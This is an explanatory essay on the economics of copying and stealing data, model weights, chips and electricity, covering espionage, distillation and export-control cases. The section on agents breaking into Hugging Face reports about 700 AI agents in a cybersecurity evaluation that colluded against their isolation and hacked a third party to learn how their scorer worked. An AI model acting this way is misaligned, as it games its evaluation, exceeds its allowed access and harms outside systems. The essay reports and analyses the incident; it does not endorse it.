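An AI agent's discoveries can also be by-products of its work. While finishing a task, an agent might work out why a program keeps crashing and save a note for next time. It needed the answer anyway, so if other agents copy the note, neither the agent nor the company running it has less reason to solve the next problem. Copying can be harmless now and later, provided the other agents don't use the discovery to compete with the company.

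This is less likely when a discovery takes a deliberate search. Suppose ten agents, each working for a different company, could all use a faster way of doing some calculation. Finding it takes 10 hours of computing time and would save each agent 15 hours. An agent on its own would look for the method, because it would save 5 hours overall. But if all ten can copy the method once any of them finds it, each would rather let another search for it.

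If the agents decide at the same time without consulting one another, each weighs a guaranteed gain of 5 hours from searching against the chance of gaining 15 hours without searching. The two options are equal when there is a one-in-three chance that at least one of the other nine will search. If all ten follow the same rule, each searches with a probability of about 4%, and there is a 64% chance that nobody does.

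Copying hasn't taken anything from anyone here, but it makes the method unlikely ever to exist. Secrecy would restore each agent's reason to search, but then all ten would each spend 10 hours finding the same thing. If the companies could instead agree to split the work of one search, each would contribute one hour and come out 14 hours ahead.

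## What an owner loses when data or weights are copied

An owner whose file is copied still has the file but may lose its exclusivity value, the part of its worth to the owner that depends on others not having it. For example, a hospital's collection of patient scans helps its own doctors no matter who else has the scans. If the collection also lets the hospital sell diagnostic software that nobody else can match, the extra income is exclusivity value.

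A copied file can also do damage that has nothing to do with what the owner earned from it, as when criminals use the patients' details for fraud. The owner's loss is therefore:

L = kE + D

Here E is the exclusivity value, k is the fraction of it that the copy destroys, and D is the other damage. D does not depend on how useful the file is, so L can exceed the file's total value before it was copied.

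In the earlier model of two agents, a file was worth the same to both. When its value to them differs, the loss share λ can be measured as L/g, the owner's loss for each dollar of the taker's gain. In the single raid, the two agents together gained only when this ratio was below one half.

### Four kinds of loss

Lost sales are the most familiar kind of loss. Suppose 1,000 people get free copies of a $100 program. Fifty of them would otherwise have bought it, and the other 950 value it at $30 on average. The owner loses $5,000 and the takers gain $33,500, so λ is about 0.15. If all 1,000 would have bought the program, the owner would lose what they save, and λ would be 1.

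It can go higher if the thief is a reseller. If 1,000 people who would have paid $100 buy stolen copies for $20 instead, the owner loses $100,000 and the thief takes in $20,000, which makes λ equal to 5. (The buyers save $80,000, but λ counts only the owner and the thief.)

A lost lead matters when the thief uses the copy to become a competitor. In a standard textbook model, several firms sell the same product at the same cost, each chooses how much to sell, and the price falls steadily as the total rises. With n firms, each one's profit is proportional to 1/(n + 1)². If a thief enters as one more seller, the robbed firm's loss share is:

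λ = ((n + 2)/(n + 1))² − 1

| Sellers before the theft | Robbed firm's loss per $1 of thief's gain | All sellers' loss per $1 of thief's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 2 | $0.78 | $1.56 |
| 3 | $0.56 | $1.69 |
| 5 | $0.36 | $1.81 |
| 10 | $0.19 | $1.90 |

A monopolist whose data or weights are copied loses more than the thief gains, because competition lowers the price both can charge. A firm that already has several competitors loses much less. But each of those competitors loses as much as the firm does, and none of them decides how well it guards its files, so the firm will guard them less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

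Exposure can make λ very large. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to press the company for a ransom. The company still had its records, and the thieves had no use for most of them except as a threat. If a stolen record sells for $1 and costs the victim $20 in replacement cards, letters and lawsuits, λ is 20.

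Someone who has a model's weights can also look for ways around its safeguards in private, for as long as they like, and then try whatever works on the owner's public service.

Some information loses its value once the wrong people know it. One example is knowledge of a software flaw that the program's maker hasn't fixed, usually because it doesn't know about it. Suppose a spy agency gets intelligence worth 10 a month from such a flaw, with a 5% chance each month that somebody notices and the maker repairs it. The flaw lasts 20 months on average and is worth 200. If a second group copies the technique and uses it carelessly, raising the monthly chance to 25%, the flaw lasts four months on average and each group gets 40. The agency loses 160 and the second group gains 40, so λ is 4.

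Similarly, a student who gets the answers to a test passes once, but the examiner may have to write a new test for everyone.

Copying an owner's bargaining limit gives a different result. Suppose the owner of a machine would accept as little as $60,000, the buyer would pay up to $100,000, and they would normally settle at $80,000. A buyer who has read the owner's notes can hold out for $61,000. The buyer gains the $19,000 that the owner loses, so λ is 1, as if the buyer had taken the money from the owner's account. The notes helped the buyer get a larger share of something rivalrous, though the notes themselves are not rivalrous. The owner would have lost nothing if a stranger with no interest in the sale had read them.

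### What East Germany gained from spying

A real value for g is hard to find because thieves rarely publish accounts. The best evidence comes from East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989 with the productivity gap between the two Germanys, industry by industry. They measured productivity as the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

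The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed significantly where the information flowed. They estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, summarized a 2017 draft of the work in which West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's. On that figure, East German productivity was about 28% of West Germany's and would have been about 24% without the spying.

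The draft's own estimate was slightly smaller, at 10.3%, but it also put the benefits at more than 500 times the cost of the spying and found an especially large effect in electronics. Glitz and Meyersson found that relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains, so g must have been close to zero for most of the stolen documents. Guarding the few valuable ones well would have prevented much of the benefit.

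The study doesn't measure what West German firms lost. Its outcome is a ratio, and copying a design doesn't make the original factory less productive, so a narrower gap mainly reflects improvement in the East. If East German factories sold most of their goods where Western firms had few customers, the commercial λ may have been close to zero. It would have been higher if a competitor in the next town had obtained the same documents. Western governments may also have counted a stronger adversary as a loss in itself, which would belong in D.

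### A skill without the people who have it

The gains from East German espionage were particularly large in industries whose technology was already close to West Germany's. One likely reason is that a blueprint leaves out a lot of what the original engineers know, such as which tolerances matter and what to do when a batch goes wrong, so it is useful only to people who already have the skills to use it.

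A thief can still have much work to do after copying the files. In a recent case, a group whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. The group then spent several days reverse-engineering the kit to recover the system's design, list of hardware parts and suppliers. To build the system, the group would still have needed the parts and a factory.

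Weights are different because they contain the skill itself in usable form. A thief can't take a person's ability to add, to use Romer's example, but a trained model's ability to write software is stored in a file. A thief who copies that file and has the chips to run it can use the model to write software without hiring, persuading or training anyone, or understanding how the model does it.

A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the training data, the tools the owner has built around the model or the methods for making its successor. If the thief can't reproduce those, the copy stays as it was on the day of the theft while the owner's models improve.

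Published assessments of weight theft mostly cover how it could happen, with little on what the owner would lose. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 kinds of attack and set out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that reaching that level would take years of further work. Their analysis helps an owner estimate a thief's chance of success, but an owner deciding how much to spend on security also needs an estimate of the loss, L.

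The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in early 2023 probably did the company very little harm. Meta had given approved researchers access to the model, and within about a week someone put the weights on a public file-sharing network. But Meta wasn't selling access to the model, and a few months later it released the next version to the public free of charge. A company that depends on subscriptions to its best model would have much more to lose.

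### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can copy what a model can do without taking its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors who distill a model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a later letter to US lawmakers, covered by Lawfare, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, using more than 25,000 accounts. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese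 lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

The Alibaba figures work out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. This helps explain why distillation is hard to guard against. Anthropic says a single prompt may look harmless, and the pattern becomes clear only when tens of thousands of similar prompts arrive from coordinated accounts.

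Distillation can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone who had stolen the old model's weights would have had to break in again to get the new model's weights.

In such attacks, Anthropic and other American companies lose the future profit that a better-equipped competitor takes from them, and the country suffers whatever harm comes from the military uses Anthropic's letter warns about. The letter said that the attacks turn "hundreds of billions of dollars in American investment" and research into a subsidy for competitors. That investment is a poor measure of L, because the companies spent the money before anyone copied anything and still have the models it paid for. The size of the investment matters more for the next model, which a company might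 not build if it expected competitors to copy it.

Fees may offset some of the loss. At a made-up price of two cents an exchange, the Alibaba accounts would have paid $576,000. A company with $1 billion in annual sales would be worse off if the resulting model took away more than about 0.06% of those sales, even before counting the cost of answering the questions.

The loss also depends on how much the copying helped the copier, which nobody outside the laboratories seems to know. Commentators disagreed about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in cyber tests and mathematics, which could be a sign of distillation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues from the model's strong results that distillation made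 at most a relatively small contribution. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model's performance but accounted for nowhere near all of it.

These are informed guesses from benchmark scores. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on 8 September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's own figures measure how much Chinese AI relies on it. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it sells a competing product and uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

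Microsoft AI (2026) claims that distillation is a faster way to acquire abilities but makes them harder to steer, though it says this while presenting a model that it says learned its abilities instead of inheriting them. If that is right, a distilled copy is worth less to the taker than copied weights would be, and it probably takes fewer customers from the owner.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have accused the same American firms of training their models on other people's work without permission. Writers still have their books and Anthropic still has Claude, so the loss in both cases depends on how many sales the copy replaces.

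### How quickly a lead wears out

Even if no one ever copies a model, its owner loses the value of having it exclusively as others catch up. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its capability index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

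Suppose a company earns an extra $100 million a month at release because its model is ahead of anything free, and this premium shrinks in a straight line to nothing as open models catch up. If the premium starts at m a month and lasts T months, the value remaining after t months is:

m(T − t)²/(2T)

The table shows this for a lead of four months and for a longer one of seven.

| Months since release | Value left, four-month lead | Value left, seven-month lead |
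|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $350 million |
| 1 | $113 million | $257 million |
| 2 | $50 million | $179 million |
| 3 | $13 million | $114 million |
| 4 | $0 | $64 million |

With a four-month lead, three quarters of the exclusivity value is gone after two months, because both the premium and the time left to earn it have halved. A thief who copies the weights one month after release and needs another month to get them running can destroy at most $50 million of the original $200 million. An owner concerned only with protecting its lead should therefore guard new weights far more heavily than old ones.

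The table includes a seven-month column because the lead is hard to measure. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, which is a slightly different comparison. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The lead also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities.

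How long a particular model keeps its lead can also differ from the average lag. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150 in Epoch's index. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 the following January, and its K2.6 reached 151.6 on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5. The uncertainty on these scores is larger than the differences between them. By April, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 several times. GPT-5.2 was already nearly 4 points ahead of GPT-5 in December, so anyone who stole GPT-5's weights then would have got a model that OpenAI itself had surpassed.

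Competitors with closed models shrink the lead sooner. By early March 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model scoring between 155 and 157. If customers regard the three as interchangeable and a thief becomes the fourth seller, the earlier formula gives the robbed company a λ of 0.56, less than half the figure for a monopolist.

Using Epoch's lag to value a theft is circular, because the lag already reflects the present amount of copying. Open models may be only four months behind partly because their makers distil closed ones. If owners could stop this, the lag might grow, and exclusive access to each model would stay valuable for longer.

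Other losses fade at different rates. The loss of personal data can hardly fade at all, because a person's date of birth and medical history stay the same for life. If a stolen model could help attackers break into computers, the theft adds danger until something equally capable is freely available. By Epoch's figures, that takes longer for cyber skills than the general average suggests.

### Spies who share a victim

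Two spies who want the same documents can each have a full copy, whereas the mining programs delete one another to get a whole processor.

In 2016 CrowdStrike found two Russian hacking groups, Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear, in the network of the US Democratic National Committee. The groups had separately stolen the same credentials, and CrowdStrike saw no sign that they were working together. One had been there for months when the other arrived, and neither had driven the other out.

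Some groups go further and share their access with each other. In October 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that a China-aligned group it calls Earth Estries had given another, Earth Naga, access to organizations it had compromised. Earth Naga did not have to break in itself. Earth Estries kept whatever it had already copied, whereas a cryptocurrency miner that shared its hacked machines in this way would give up half its income.

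Although the documents are nonrival, undisturbed access to them is partly rivalrous, because one intruder's discovery can expose the others. Suppose a careful group has a 2% chance of being noticed each month and a clumsy one has a 30% chance. Alone, the careful group could expect to stay for 50 months. If the owner would find and remove both groups after noticing either one, the chance of removal is 31.4% a month, and the careful group can expect to stay for about three months.

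Intelligence agencies seem to worry about this. In 2018, researchers at Hungary's CrySyS Lab analyzed leaked tools from the US National Security Agency that checked newly hacked computers for traces of dozens of other hacking groups. Some of the accompanying messages told the operator to pull back.

Spies also steal from one another. British and American agencies reported in 2019 that the Russian group Turla had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them to reach its own victims. Turla also copied files and keystroke records that revealed what the Iranians were doing. It can be a serious loss for a spy when another spy learns its methods, even if both keep collecting the same documents. So spies can coexist more easily than miners, but the fact that data can be copied doesn't guarantee that they will.

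### Agents that broke in to learn how they would be graded

AI agents have also shared access to a victim's systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

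The evaluation organization METR investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

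The accounts differ on what the agents were after. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported in July that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI's August report says more broadly that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than getting the answers.

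METR reasons that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of starting to communicate they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they hoped that seeing other runs of the test would show them how to pass that check. The two August reports may be partly compatible, since an agent could look for solutions to learn what a passing attempt looks like. METR's ranking of the motives is less certain than its account of what happened, because its team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI models to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

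METR believes OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were worried about. If so, the agents could have passed with the answers they had, and the information they wanted from Hugging Face was almost useless to them. An attacker's effort depends on what it expects to gain, so an owner can face a determined attack over something that is useless to the attacker.

The same mistaken belief made the answers seem harmful. Agents thought that anyone who had seen a flag by the wrong route would be disqualified, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. They treated an extra copy of a file as a liability, although one usually does its holder no harm.

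The size of the group fits Esteban and Ray's account of prizes that members can share without dividing. One agent's passing score took nothing from another's, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Self-interest doesn't explain all of this, because some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, and METR found a general inclination to help their "peers". The agents were also mostly copies of the same few models, so 700 of them joining is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be.

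Hugging Face still had its code and data afterwards, so its losses would have come from exposed credentials, compromised servers and the work of finding out what the agents had done. METR estimates that its own investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The ratio of loss to gain, L/g, still has almost no upper limit, because the agents gained so little of real value.

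## Chips and electricity, which every copy needs

Making a thousand copies of an AI model's weights costs almost nothing, but running them all takes about a thousand times as much compute and electricity as running one. Copying therefore leaves chips and power as scarce as before, and it can give more people a reason to fight over them.

### When both sides get a better algorithm

Suppose two agents each hold 100 units of compute, and each unit produces output worth 1. They also compete for another 100 units that neither holds yet. Those units are worth 100 to each agent, so by the ratio rule each spends 25 trying to get them. Each has an even chance of winning, so it gains 50 on average minus the 25 it spends, which raises its average payoff from 100 to 125.

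One agent then finds an algorithm that doubles the output of each unit of compute, and the other copies it. Each now produces 200 from the compute it already had. But the contested stock is also worth 200, so each spends 50 fighting over it. Both are still much better off, with payoffs of 250.

The table includes the stage before the second agent copies the algorithm.

| Who has the algorithm | Finder spends | Other agent spends | Finder's payoff | Other agent's payoff |
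|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 125 | 125 |
| Only the finder | 44 | 22 | 289 | 111 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 |

The finder loses 39 when the other agent copies the algorithm, even though the finder can still use it and the two don't compete for customers. The copier gains 139, so λ is about 0.28. The finder loses because the copier now wants the contested compute as much as the finder does and fights harder for it.

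The rise from 25 to 50 depends on the agents fighting with something whose price hasn't changed, such as guards or lawyers. If they fight with compute, for example by running programs that search for security holes, diverting a unit now means giving up twice as much output. The prize has also doubled, so each agent still diverts 25 of its 100 units, as it did before the discovery. This holds even if the algorithm also makes each unit twice as good at attacking, since both sides improve equally.

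The example also assumes there is always more useful work to do. If each agent needed only 100 units of output, the algorithm would let it produce them with half its compute, and neither agent would have any use for the contested stock. Similarly, if doubling the output on sale halved its price per unit, compute would earn no more than before.

### An economy that runs on compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute is the scarce input. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of human work with a finite amount of compute. He calls AGI the recipe and compute the ingredient. The recipe is nonrival, meaning that any number of users can follow it at once, but compute is rivalrous because whatever one user is using is unavailable to the others.

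Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He shows that if compute keeps growing, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

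output = A × (compute + the compute that would replace all human work)

Here A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them.

If replacing everyone's work would take 100 units of compute, people earn half of all income when the economy has 100 units, 10% when it has 900, and 1% when it has 9,900. Their wages don't fall as compute grows, but all the added income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo assumes competitive markets and leaves out theft. If his result is right, almost everything worth taking in such an economy is a machine or a legal claim to one.

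The value of a unit of compute depends on whether compute or algorithms are holding the economy back. If compute is the constraint, its value per unit falls towards a floor, A, as more of it arrives. If algorithms are the constraint, its value can jump each time somebody works out how to automate another task. Restrepo also considers an economy where AI does scientific research and the stock of knowledge multiplies the output of every unit of compute. In that economy, new discoveries keep making each chip more valuable, even if anyone can copy the discoveries.

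All this describes a distant limit. Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even on the lowest figure, eight billion brains would have 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If compute doubled every year, it would take about 16 years to draw level. (This is only a rough guide, because a brain's raw capacity may be a poor measure of the compute needed to do its owner's job.)

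Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question whether compute would be the only constraint, because materials, space and energy could also limit growth and AI can't necessarily replace them. Restrepo partly allows for this by treating compute and energy as a bundle for physical work. He also concedes that total wages could fall below their old level if people had to compete with AI for some other finite resource.

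Better algorithms can also substitute for chips. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. An agent short of chips might therefore gain more by copying an algorithm than by seizing a few servers. But once its rivals have the algorithm too, the agents with more chips can do more.

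Their other main objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If chips become more valuable, factories can make more of them, which lowers both their price and the reward for stealing them. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this growth will stay cheap. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

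Two other papers consider different bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that moving around and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more compute than mathematics. People might therefore keep some essential physical jobs, and a substantial share of income, for a very long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real constraint is the cost of having people check AI agents' work, because unchecked work can look useful while doing damage.

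If either paper is right, AI agents would also fight over skilled people. An agent could hire them away from a rival or force them to work, but couldn't copy them. Both papers' models are theoretical, and their conclusions differ partly because of different assumptions about which jobs machines will do cheaply.

### Stealing the chips themselves

A thief can take computing time remotely, but someone who wants the chips themselves has to move them or get control of the building they are in. An AI agent would need people or robots to move them. It could also buy the chips, or steal them by using forged papers to redirect a delivery.

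Criminals already combine this kind of fraud with physical theft. In October 2026, NBC reported that thieves had stolen over $100 million of data-centre equipment in transit since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. The thieves got into freight companies' online accounts, looked up what was moving and when, and posed as legitimate carriers.

An AI agent could do that part of the job, but people still had to drive the trucks. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* reports that a trailer carrying $13 million of server equipment disappeared after a car hit its escort vehicle. In a similar theft of about $10 million of server parts, a tracking app apparently received false coordinates.

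Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* covers a WIRED investigation of two such attacks. WIRED couldn't confirm them with five law enforcement agencies, though two freight-security specialists corroborated them. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* describes a theft without violence, in which thieves posing as a food carrier collected the hardware by truck in Oakland on 29 August. Police received a report only on 13 September.

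The freight-crime database CargoNet recorded 677 thefts of all kinds in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier. But estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, so the average loss per theft roughly tripled. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from computer equipment.

Stolen cargo usually sells at a steep discount, so the thief gains less than the owner loses. American export controls have changed this for AI servers. Nvidia's DGX B300 costs about $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million on the black market in China. If the thief received the full Chinese price, the thief's gain, g, would be twice the owner's loss, L. By the formula for a single raid, two thirds of the thief's attempts would succeed, and the thief and owner together would break even.

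Smugglers and dealers take a share. If the thieves kept 40% of the Chinese price, they would get $440,000, less than the server costs to replace. Investigators suspect much of the equipment goes abroad, but IBTimes UK reports that nobody has publicly established where individual shipments ended up.

### Chips that somebody bought

Smugglers can supply the same buyers without stealing chips. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the indictment alleges $2.5 billion of orders through a company in Southeast Asia, with at least $510 million of servers diverted to China. The FBI said the defendants set out fake equipment for auditors to count.

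*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (US Department of Justice, 2026) describes another case, in which prosecutors accuse the owner of a Californian technology company of smuggling servers to China. Both cases are allegations, but others have ended in convictions. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips.

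When chips are smuggled to China, the manufacturer gets its money and the buyer gets the servers, so neither steals from the other. The American government loses, because it wanted China to go without the chips. Its loss is similar to what the holder of a secret loses when someone else learns it, although one party's use of a chip, unlike a secret, leaves less for others. If chips are in short supply, a lawful customer also can't buy the one that was smuggled.

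A Chinese company can also control chips without possessing them, by renting time on them in another country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* describes a rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, about the maximum output of 750 Nvidia H100s.

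### Finding a stolen chip

A stolen chip is easier to trace than a copied file. The chip is in one place at a time, and its maker can give it a secret key that proves which chip it is. The owner of a copied file has no general way to find the copies.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending it a message, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres of cable away, which rules out Shanghai. The person holding the chip can delay the reply to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The test works only if the reply comes from that chip and the holder can't copy the key that identifies it to another machine.

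Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that location checks are appealing because the American bureau that enforces export controls has very few resources to follow smugglers through many countries and companies. The Chip Security Act would require checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was close to becoming law at the beginning of December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

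*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version proposed in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way of telling whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Either electronic checks or regular inventories by inspectors could qualify. The June text doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not have helped to find servers that disappeared on a Californian road unless somebody exported them. It explicitly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip working outside an approved area. The final law could differ, although Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little.

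Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already help track chips. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, it was optional and could read information from a GPU but not change its settings. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) based outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person.

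The coverage has gaps. NVIDIA's technical documentation lists cryptographic identity checks for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Before the new requirement, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A thief can also leave the software uninstalled. Nvidia would then know that a chip had stopped reporting, but not whether it was in China, in a warehouse or broken.

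### Switching it off

A remote switch would reduce what a thief could gain even if nobody recovered the chip. Suppose a chip is useful for four years and its owner can disable it 30 days after a theft. The thief gets about 2% of its working life, plus the resale value of the memory and other parts. A buyer who knows about the switch will pay less for the chip.

The table applies the earlier formulas to a stolen server that is worth 100 to each side but may end up useless to the thief.

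| Chance that the server stops working | g | Chance of successful theft | Thief's payoff | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50% | +25 | −75 |
| 50% | 50 | 33% | +6 | −56 |
| 80% | 20 | 17% | +1 | −31 |

Disabling a stolen server benefits its owner only because thieves then put less effort into stealing, as with stolen tokens that an issuer freezes and keeps. When a theft succeeds, disabling the server does not return it to the owner, and it leaves less computing power overall than if the thief had used it.

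Nvidia's chips have no kill switch, and the company strongly opposes adding one. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would give hackers a single point from which to shut down machines in hospitals, cars and air-traffic systems. Such a switch would make each chip less attractive to steal, but it would also create a new secret that controls every chip at once.

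Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips is worth $4 billion and thieves take one chip in a thousand each year. A shutdown switch that halved those thefts would save $2 million a year. If the switch also created a one in 2,000 chance each year that somebody would permanently disable the whole fleet, the expected loss would also be $2 million a year. Nobody seems to know the real figures. The owner could reduce the risk of losing the fleet by requiring several people to approve each shutdown, or by making every shutdown reversible.

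A weaker version of the switch already exists. Nvidia said in a release quoted by AP that it gives no service or support to systems that smugglers have diverted. Withholding support won't stop a stolen server, but it will make the server harder to keep running.

### Electricity that goes to someone else

A thief can't easily carry electricity away either. A battery the size of a shipping container holds about 4 megawatt-hours, so running a 100-megawatt data centre for one day would take about 600 of them. So people who want somebody else's electricity divert it along a wire or persuade whoever controls the grid to give it to them.

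In November 2025, Malaysia's energy ministry estimated that cryptocurrency miners stealing electricity had cost the national utility about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020. It counted nearly 14,000 premises, an average loss of about $80,000 each. Miners typically connect their machines ahead of the meter, so the utility keeps generating the power but can't bill for it. The miners' gain may be well below the utility's loss, because some of them wouldn't mine if they had to pay for the electricity.

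AI companies have less reason to steal power in this way, because electricity is a smaller part of their costs. A DGX B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it for a year costs about $12,000, or roughly 2% of its American price. These companies do need a large connection to the grid. A megawatt can run about 70 of these servers, not counting cooling, and that many servers cost nearly $39 million. If the servers lose their value evenly over four years, a company that buys them and then waits a year for power loses almost $10 million per megawatt.

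The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. That would raise their average draw from 47 gigawatts to 108. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted almost 2,300 gigawatts of power plants and storage waiting for grid connections at the end of 2024. Large electricity users are also waiting. By the end of 2025, new users, mostly data centres, had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the highest demand it had ever met. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so many of these projects will never exist.

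Only one company can hold each place in such a queue, and companies compete for places with applications, deposits and lobbying. A landlord can also reallocate power that a tenant already has. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated it over suspected chip diversion, which it denies. In April 2026, its landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

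Attackers can cut off other people's electricity more easily than they can take it for themselves. In December 2015, hackers took control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers, but got none of that power themselves. An agent might do the same to weaken a rival, but this would not help it run more copies of itself unless the grid sent it the spare power.

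### Coffee, oil and conquered factories

Wars between people provide some evidence on whether the kind of prize affects how much people fight. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) compared violence across Colombian municipalities as world coffee and oil prices changed, and found that price changes had opposite effects for the two commodities. Violence increased more in places that grew more coffee when coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s, and more in places that produced oil when oil prices rose.

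Dube and Vargas's explanation is that growing coffee takes many workers, so a fall in its price lowers wages and makes it easier for armed groups to recruit. They say oil needs few workers but brings in money that armed groups can extort from local governments, so a higher price makes violence more profitable.

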